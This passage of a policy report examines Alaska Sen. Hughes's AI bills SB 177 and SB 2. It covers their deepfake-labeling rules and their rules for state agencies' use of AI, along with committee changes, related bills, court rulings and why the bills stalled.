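Her known statements on AI concern misuse, privacy, elections, government efficiency and economic growth. None addresses the possibility of advanced systems escaping human control. The 2024 letter comes closest by listing "loss of control" among public concerns, but it proposes nothing specific about it.

Hughes was enthusiastic about data centers. Her campaign promised in *Fiscal Strength* to "position Alaska for AI data centers and tech hubs." Alaska had little of this industry. Anchorage had one sizable data center that rented space to customers and none of the huge ones that technology companies run, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *After Local Zoning* (2026). In May 2026 the state Senate passed SB 250, a bill to regulate large data centers, and sent it to the House. Brooks (2026) reported in *Where do Alaska's four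 governor candidates stand on data centers?* that the four candidates who reached the general election for governor were split. Dave Bronson and Treg Taylor saw an economic opportunity, while Kreiss-Tomkins and Bernadette Wilson, whom Hughes endorsed, advised caution.

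## What SB 177 and SB 2 would have required, and what became of them

Hughes's bills would have required labels on deepfakes in election material and set rules for state agencies that use AI to make decisions about individuals. She introduced SB 177 in January 2024. In April the Senate State Affairs Committee adopted a committee substitute, a rewritten version that replaces the original. Hughes introduced SB 2, with nearly the same text, in January 2025. Neither bill became law.

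| Subject | SB 177 as introduced | Committee substitute and SB 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes that need a label | Those meant to injure a candidate or party or deceive voters | Any about a candidate or ballot proposition, except satire and some news coverage |
| Remedy for a missing label | None specified | Damages, legal fees and court orders |
| AI systems that agencies must list and assess | All | Generative AI only |
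| Impact assessments | Posted online | Kept within government |
| Sharing a person's data between agencies | With consent | With notice |
| Whom a harmed person can sue | The state or an employee | The agency only |
| State police investigations | No exemption | Exempt from most rules |

### Which deepfakes needed a label

The Alaska State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 177* (2024) defined a deepfake as a realistic but false image, audio recording or video of a person, produced with machine learning or a similarly complex computing technique. The image or recording also had to make a reasonable person think that someone had said or done something that never happened, or give a fundamentally different impression from the unaltered original. The bill's label was "This communication has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence."

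After Kawasaki's question about Photoshop, Hughes wanted a technology-neutral rule, but Spence Purnell of the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, thought the wording was already too broad. The committee sided with Hughes. The Alaska State Legislature's *CS for Senate Bill No. 177(STA)* (2024) applied the rule to any computing technique and ended the label with "or by another means." Without those words, the label would have been false for a picture someone had altered by hand in Photoshop. But the longer label is vaguer, since voters could not tell from it whether AI was involved. The rule was also not fully technology-neutral, because it would not have covered a recording of an actor imitating a candidate.

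The committee also dropped the test of intent to injure or deceive. Sen. Bill Wielechowski, an Anchorage Democrat, had objected that the test was subjective and suggested simply requiring a label. Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, replied that a narrower rule was more likely to survive in court, according to the Alaska State Legislature's minutes. But he also saw a risk of viewpoint discrimination, since a rule about injury burdens attacks on a candidate but not praise. He said that covering political communications more broadly, as the committee did, was one way to reduce that risk.

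A broader rule requires more labels. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favors innovation, warned that voters would stop noticing labels if they were everywhere. He wanted to allow simple edits made with the candidate's consent, but the committee did not add that exception.

Hughes told the committee in April 2025 that campaigns had used AI to translate candidates' speeches, which she considered a good use, and that she wanted SB 2 to cover only deception. According to the Alaska State Legislature's minutes, she described a deepfake as something that both shows an event that never happened and changes the viewer's impression. Under the Alaska State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 2* (2025), meeting either condition was enough. A realistic video of a candidate speaking fluent Yup'ik, a language the candidate does not know, would probably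 have needed a label even if the translation was perfect.

Robert Weissman, president of the consumer group Public Citizen, asked for stronger enforcement, court orders and an exemption for satire, and the committee added all three. The bill would have let candidates and registered groups campaigning on ballot propositions sue anyone who made or commissioned an unlabeled deepfake, or removed its label, and ask a court to stop its distribution. Someone who only reposted it would not have been liable. Hughes had acknowledged in February 2024 that people might copy and share a video before a court could act.

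The substitute also protected stations that are paid to air other people's ads. Kawasaki objected that a station could knowingly profit from a fake, and Hughes's aide replied that lawsuits would target the creator. SB 2, probably by accident, made this exemption much wider, so that it covered not just the station but any deepfake the station was paid to air. Read literally, this would have let a campaign avoid the label by buying television time, though a court might well have rejected that reading.

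### The New Hampshire robocall

Hughes's slides at both hearings included a fake call from New Hampshire. Just before the state's January 2024 presidential primary, thousands of voters heard a voice like Joe Biden's urging them not to vote. Kawasaki said that Alaska's bill would not have penalized the call, which did not clearly state that it came from Biden. He was right that the original text set no penalty of its own, but the call would probably have needed a label, because the test was whether a reasonable person would believe the voice was Biden's.

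The substitute and SB 2 would have required the label to be read aloud at the beginning and end of the call, exposing the deception. If the label was missing, Biden could have sued the person who made the recording and Steve Kramer, the consultant who commissioned it, provided a court treated Biden as a candidate when his supporters were writing in his name. But the calls went out two days before the primary, which left little time to get a court order. Voters who stayed home could not have sued.

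Weissman suggested a rule against deepfakes that deter or mislead voters, but the committee did not add one. A deepfake of an election official announcing the wrong polling hours would therefore have needed no label unless it also identified a candidate or proposition. Weissman believed the robocall was already illegal under New Hampshire law. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him in June 2025 of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

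### Label laws in court and in practice

Persily told the committee in 2025 that a blanket ban on AI in political communications would be unconstitutional, but that courts accept disclosure rules. He cited *Citizens United*, the 2010 case in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate political spending but upheld disclaimers on ads. The comparison is imperfect because those disclaimers identified who was responsible for an ad, while Hughes's label would have required speakers to describe their own message as manipulated.

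In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge blocked most of California's law on election deepfakes in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. The plaintiff, Christopher Kohls, had used AI to make a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad. The law banned certain deceptive election content and allowed parody only with a label at least as large as any other text on screen. The judge found that such a label would fill the whole screen in Kohls's video. SB 2 carried less legal risk because it banned no deepfakes, exempted parody and required only that viewers could easily see the label. But it applied all year, while California's law covered limited periods around elections.

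In January 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota refused to block that state's deepfake law because Kohls, who also sued there, lacked standing and a legislator who joined the suit had waited too long. Since these reasons were procedural, the ruling gives little indication of whether such laws are constitutional.

To enforce SB 2, a candidate would have had to notice an unlabeled fake, identify its maker and sue. Castro also pointed out that such rules bind legitimate campaigns but not foreign propagandists.

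It is also unclear how much harm the labels would have prevented. Hughes told the committee in 2025 that U.S. research had found that deepfakes spread misinformation but did not change election outcomes. Persily thought the greater danger was that people would stop believing genuine recordings.

### What agencies would have had to do

The rules for agencies applied mainly to "consequential decisions." SB 177 originally defined these as decisions that could have a legal or significant effect on a person. The substitute and SB 2 listed the affected interests as legal rights, employment, finances, health and licensure.

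Every two years, the Department of Administration would have published an inventory of the AI systems that agencies used for such decisions, with each system's name, vendor and general uses. Agencies would have completed an impact assessment of each system before using it and at least every two years after that. Each assessment would have had to cover, among other things, how well the system worked, who oversaw it, its security risks and any unlawful discrimination.

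Suppose that a nurse applies for a license and the licensing agency uses generative AI to judge the application. Under SB 2, the case would go as follows:

1. Before using the system, the agency assesses it. The vendor must meet federal security standards, and the system cannot use data hosted in a country that the state has designated a foreign adversary.
2. The agency tells the nurse that it uses the system. It needs the nurse's consent before collecting sensitive data for it, such as a Social Security number or bank records.
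3. If another agency sends over the nurse's records, it must notify the nurse, unless the law requires the transfer.
4. The system cannot use facial recognition or other biometric identification, emotion recognition, subliminal manipulation or social scoring.
5. If the agency refuses the license, the nurse can appeal and have a person review the case.
6. If the agency breaks these rules or is grossly negligent, and this harms the nurse, the nurse can sue for damages, punitive damages and full legal fees.

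These are substantial rights, but the bill guaranteed human review only on appeal, so nobody would have had to check the refusal before it took effect. The agency would not have had to explain the system's reasoning, which would have made an appeal harder to argue. The bill also did not specify what would happen if the nurse refused consent. If the system made a mistake even though the agency had followed the rules, the nurse could have appealed but would have had no claim under the bill.

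### Why the agency rules became narrower

Hughes wanted to limit the rules to generative AI mainly because of cost. In February 2024, she said SB 177 had a large fiscal note, the official estimate of a bill's cost to the state, because it covered rules-based AI, which follows fixed instructions. She compared such programs to an Excel spreadsheet.

The change was smaller than the term "generative AI" suggests. The term usually means systems that produce text, images or other content, but the substitute defined it as any system that infers how to generate outputs from its input. That is very close to the European Union's definition of AI in general, and Persily had encouraged the committee to look at the EU's definitions. The substitute's definition would cover software that learned from old applications to predict which nurses might face discipline. The banned uses, security standards and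 limits on foreign data also still applied to rules-based AI. This breadth may be one reason SB 2 remained expensive, with a fiscal note that included $5.6 million for operations and $2.5 million for contractual services.

The change from consent to notice for data transfers was more practical. Hughes had learned how many applications the departments shared on the state's online portal, and requiring consent for each transfer could have slowed ordinary services. But notice, unlike consent, does not let people stop a transfer.

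The committee also exempted systems that the Department of Public Safety uses to investigate crimes, find missing people or deal with emergencies. The department could have used facial recognition for these purposes without assessing the system or notifying the people it identified. The public inventory would have omitted what these systems did. The bans on emotion recognition, manipulation and social scoring would still have applied. Hughes's drone task force had been stricter and would have required the police to get a court order.

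The worst change for transparency was that impact assessments would no longer be published. According to the Alaska State Legislature's minutes, Hughes told the committee in April 2024 that industry had asked for this change because publication could damage a developer or vendor. She argued that if a tool disappeared from the inventory, the public would know there had been a problem. That is a poor substitute, because an agency might also drop a tool when a contract ends or a better product appears. An agency could also keep using a flawed system without the public learning what its assessment had found. Residents might still have obtained some assessments through public records requests, since the bill made only certain police information confidential.

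### Hughes's descriptions of SB 2

Some of Hughes's materials described SB 2 inaccurately, mostly by repeating parts of the original SB 177. In their slides, Hughes and Preston told the committee that agencies would need consent to share data with each other, but the bill required only notice. They also listed multi-factor authentication as the security rule for vendors, though the substitute had replaced it with a broader federal standard.

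In the sponsor statement, Hughes promised a "public report" of impact assessments and described the deepfake rule as covering material altered "with the intention to mislead." The bill did not require a public report or include an intent test. *SB 2 An Act Relating to Artificial Intelligence Sectional Analysis* (Hughes, 2025) correctly described the notice rule and the security standard but again described the assessments as public.

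These look like leftovers rather than an attempt to mislead, but they made the bill sound more protective of privacy and more open than it was. A legislator who relied on the summaries would have been wrong about two of the bill's main safeguards.

### How the bills stalled

SB 177 left the State Affairs Committee in April 2024, about three weeks before the session ended. Wielechowski and Sen. Jesse Bjorkman recommended passing it, Sen. Kelly Merrick made no recommendation and Kawasaki recommended amending it, according to Open States' *SB 177*. The bill then went to the Judiciary Committee and never reached the Finance Committee, which was also due to consider it.

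SB 2 did not get that far. Its only hearing was on 29 April 2025, again about three weeks before the end of the session, with three of the State Affairs Committee's five members present. The invited witnesses generally favored the bill. Sen. Elvi Gray-Jackson, an Anchorage Democrat, offered to help lower its cost, and Kawasaki said he would work with Hughes to speed it up. Hughes said the high cost estimate was unnecessary because AI should save work. Kawasaki held the bill that day, and it was still in his committee when Hughes resigned in November. The Alaska State Legislature's *Bill History/Action for Legislature* lists no later action. Cost and late hearings seem to have hurt the bills more than open opposition.

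The State Affairs Committee also proposed an AI task force in SB 262, which left the committee on the same day as SB 177. The committee had added four legislators to the task force's proposed membership. A task force could only have studied the problem, and in 2025 legislators were still considering a resolution to create one. By then, Gray-Jackson thought AI was moving too fast for a task force.

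SB 33, from Republican Sen. Mike Cronk, dealt only with deepfakes. It would have banned unlabeled deepfakes in campaign material and made it easier to sue for defamation by treating a defamatory deepfake as harmful without further proof. Persily noted that public figures would still have to prove "actual malice," meaning that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. The committee heard SB 33 on the same day as SB 2 and held both bills.

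SB 64, a large election bill that Wielechowski led, came closest to creating a deepfake rule. Its drafters removed the deepfake section from an early version, as the Alaska State Legislature's *Senate Bill 64 Election Reform Summary of Changes* shows, but the section was back by the time the Senate voted. The Alaska State Legislature's *CSSB 64(FIN) am* banned the knowing use of AI deepfakes to influence an election, with a label or satire as a defense. It was narrower than SB 2 because it covered only material that viewers could reasonably understand as an appeal to vote for or against a specific candidate. Its list of media did not include telephone calls, so it might well not have covered the New Hampshire robocall.

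At the SB 2 hearing, Hughes suggested removing the bill's deepfake section because other legislation now covered the subject. Less than two weeks later, on 12 May 2025, she voted against SB 64, the only one of these bills to pass either chamber with a deepfake rule. The Senate passed it 14–6, with Cronk also voting no, according to the Alaska State Legislature's *Senate Journal* (2025). Her vote is weak evidence of her view on deepfakes, because the bill also covered ballot drop boxes, voter rolls and many other disputed matters.

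The House removed that rule. On 23 March 2026, it adopted a version whose title no longer mentioned synthetic media, the bill's term for deepfakes, according to the Alaska State Legislature's *House Journal* (2026). The rule may have been dropped because negotiators could not agree on it. Wielechowski had told the House Finance Committee that they put such matters aside, according to The Alaska Current's *‘Delicate balance’ election bill clears the House* (2026). The House passed the bill 23–16 that day, and the Senate agreed 16–4 two days later. Dunleavy vetoed it on 29 April. An attempt to override the veto failed on 4 May, when 38 legislators voted for it and 22 against, two votes short of the 40 needed, according to Ballotpedia's *Dunleavy vetoed both election bills the Alaska Legislature passed* (2026).
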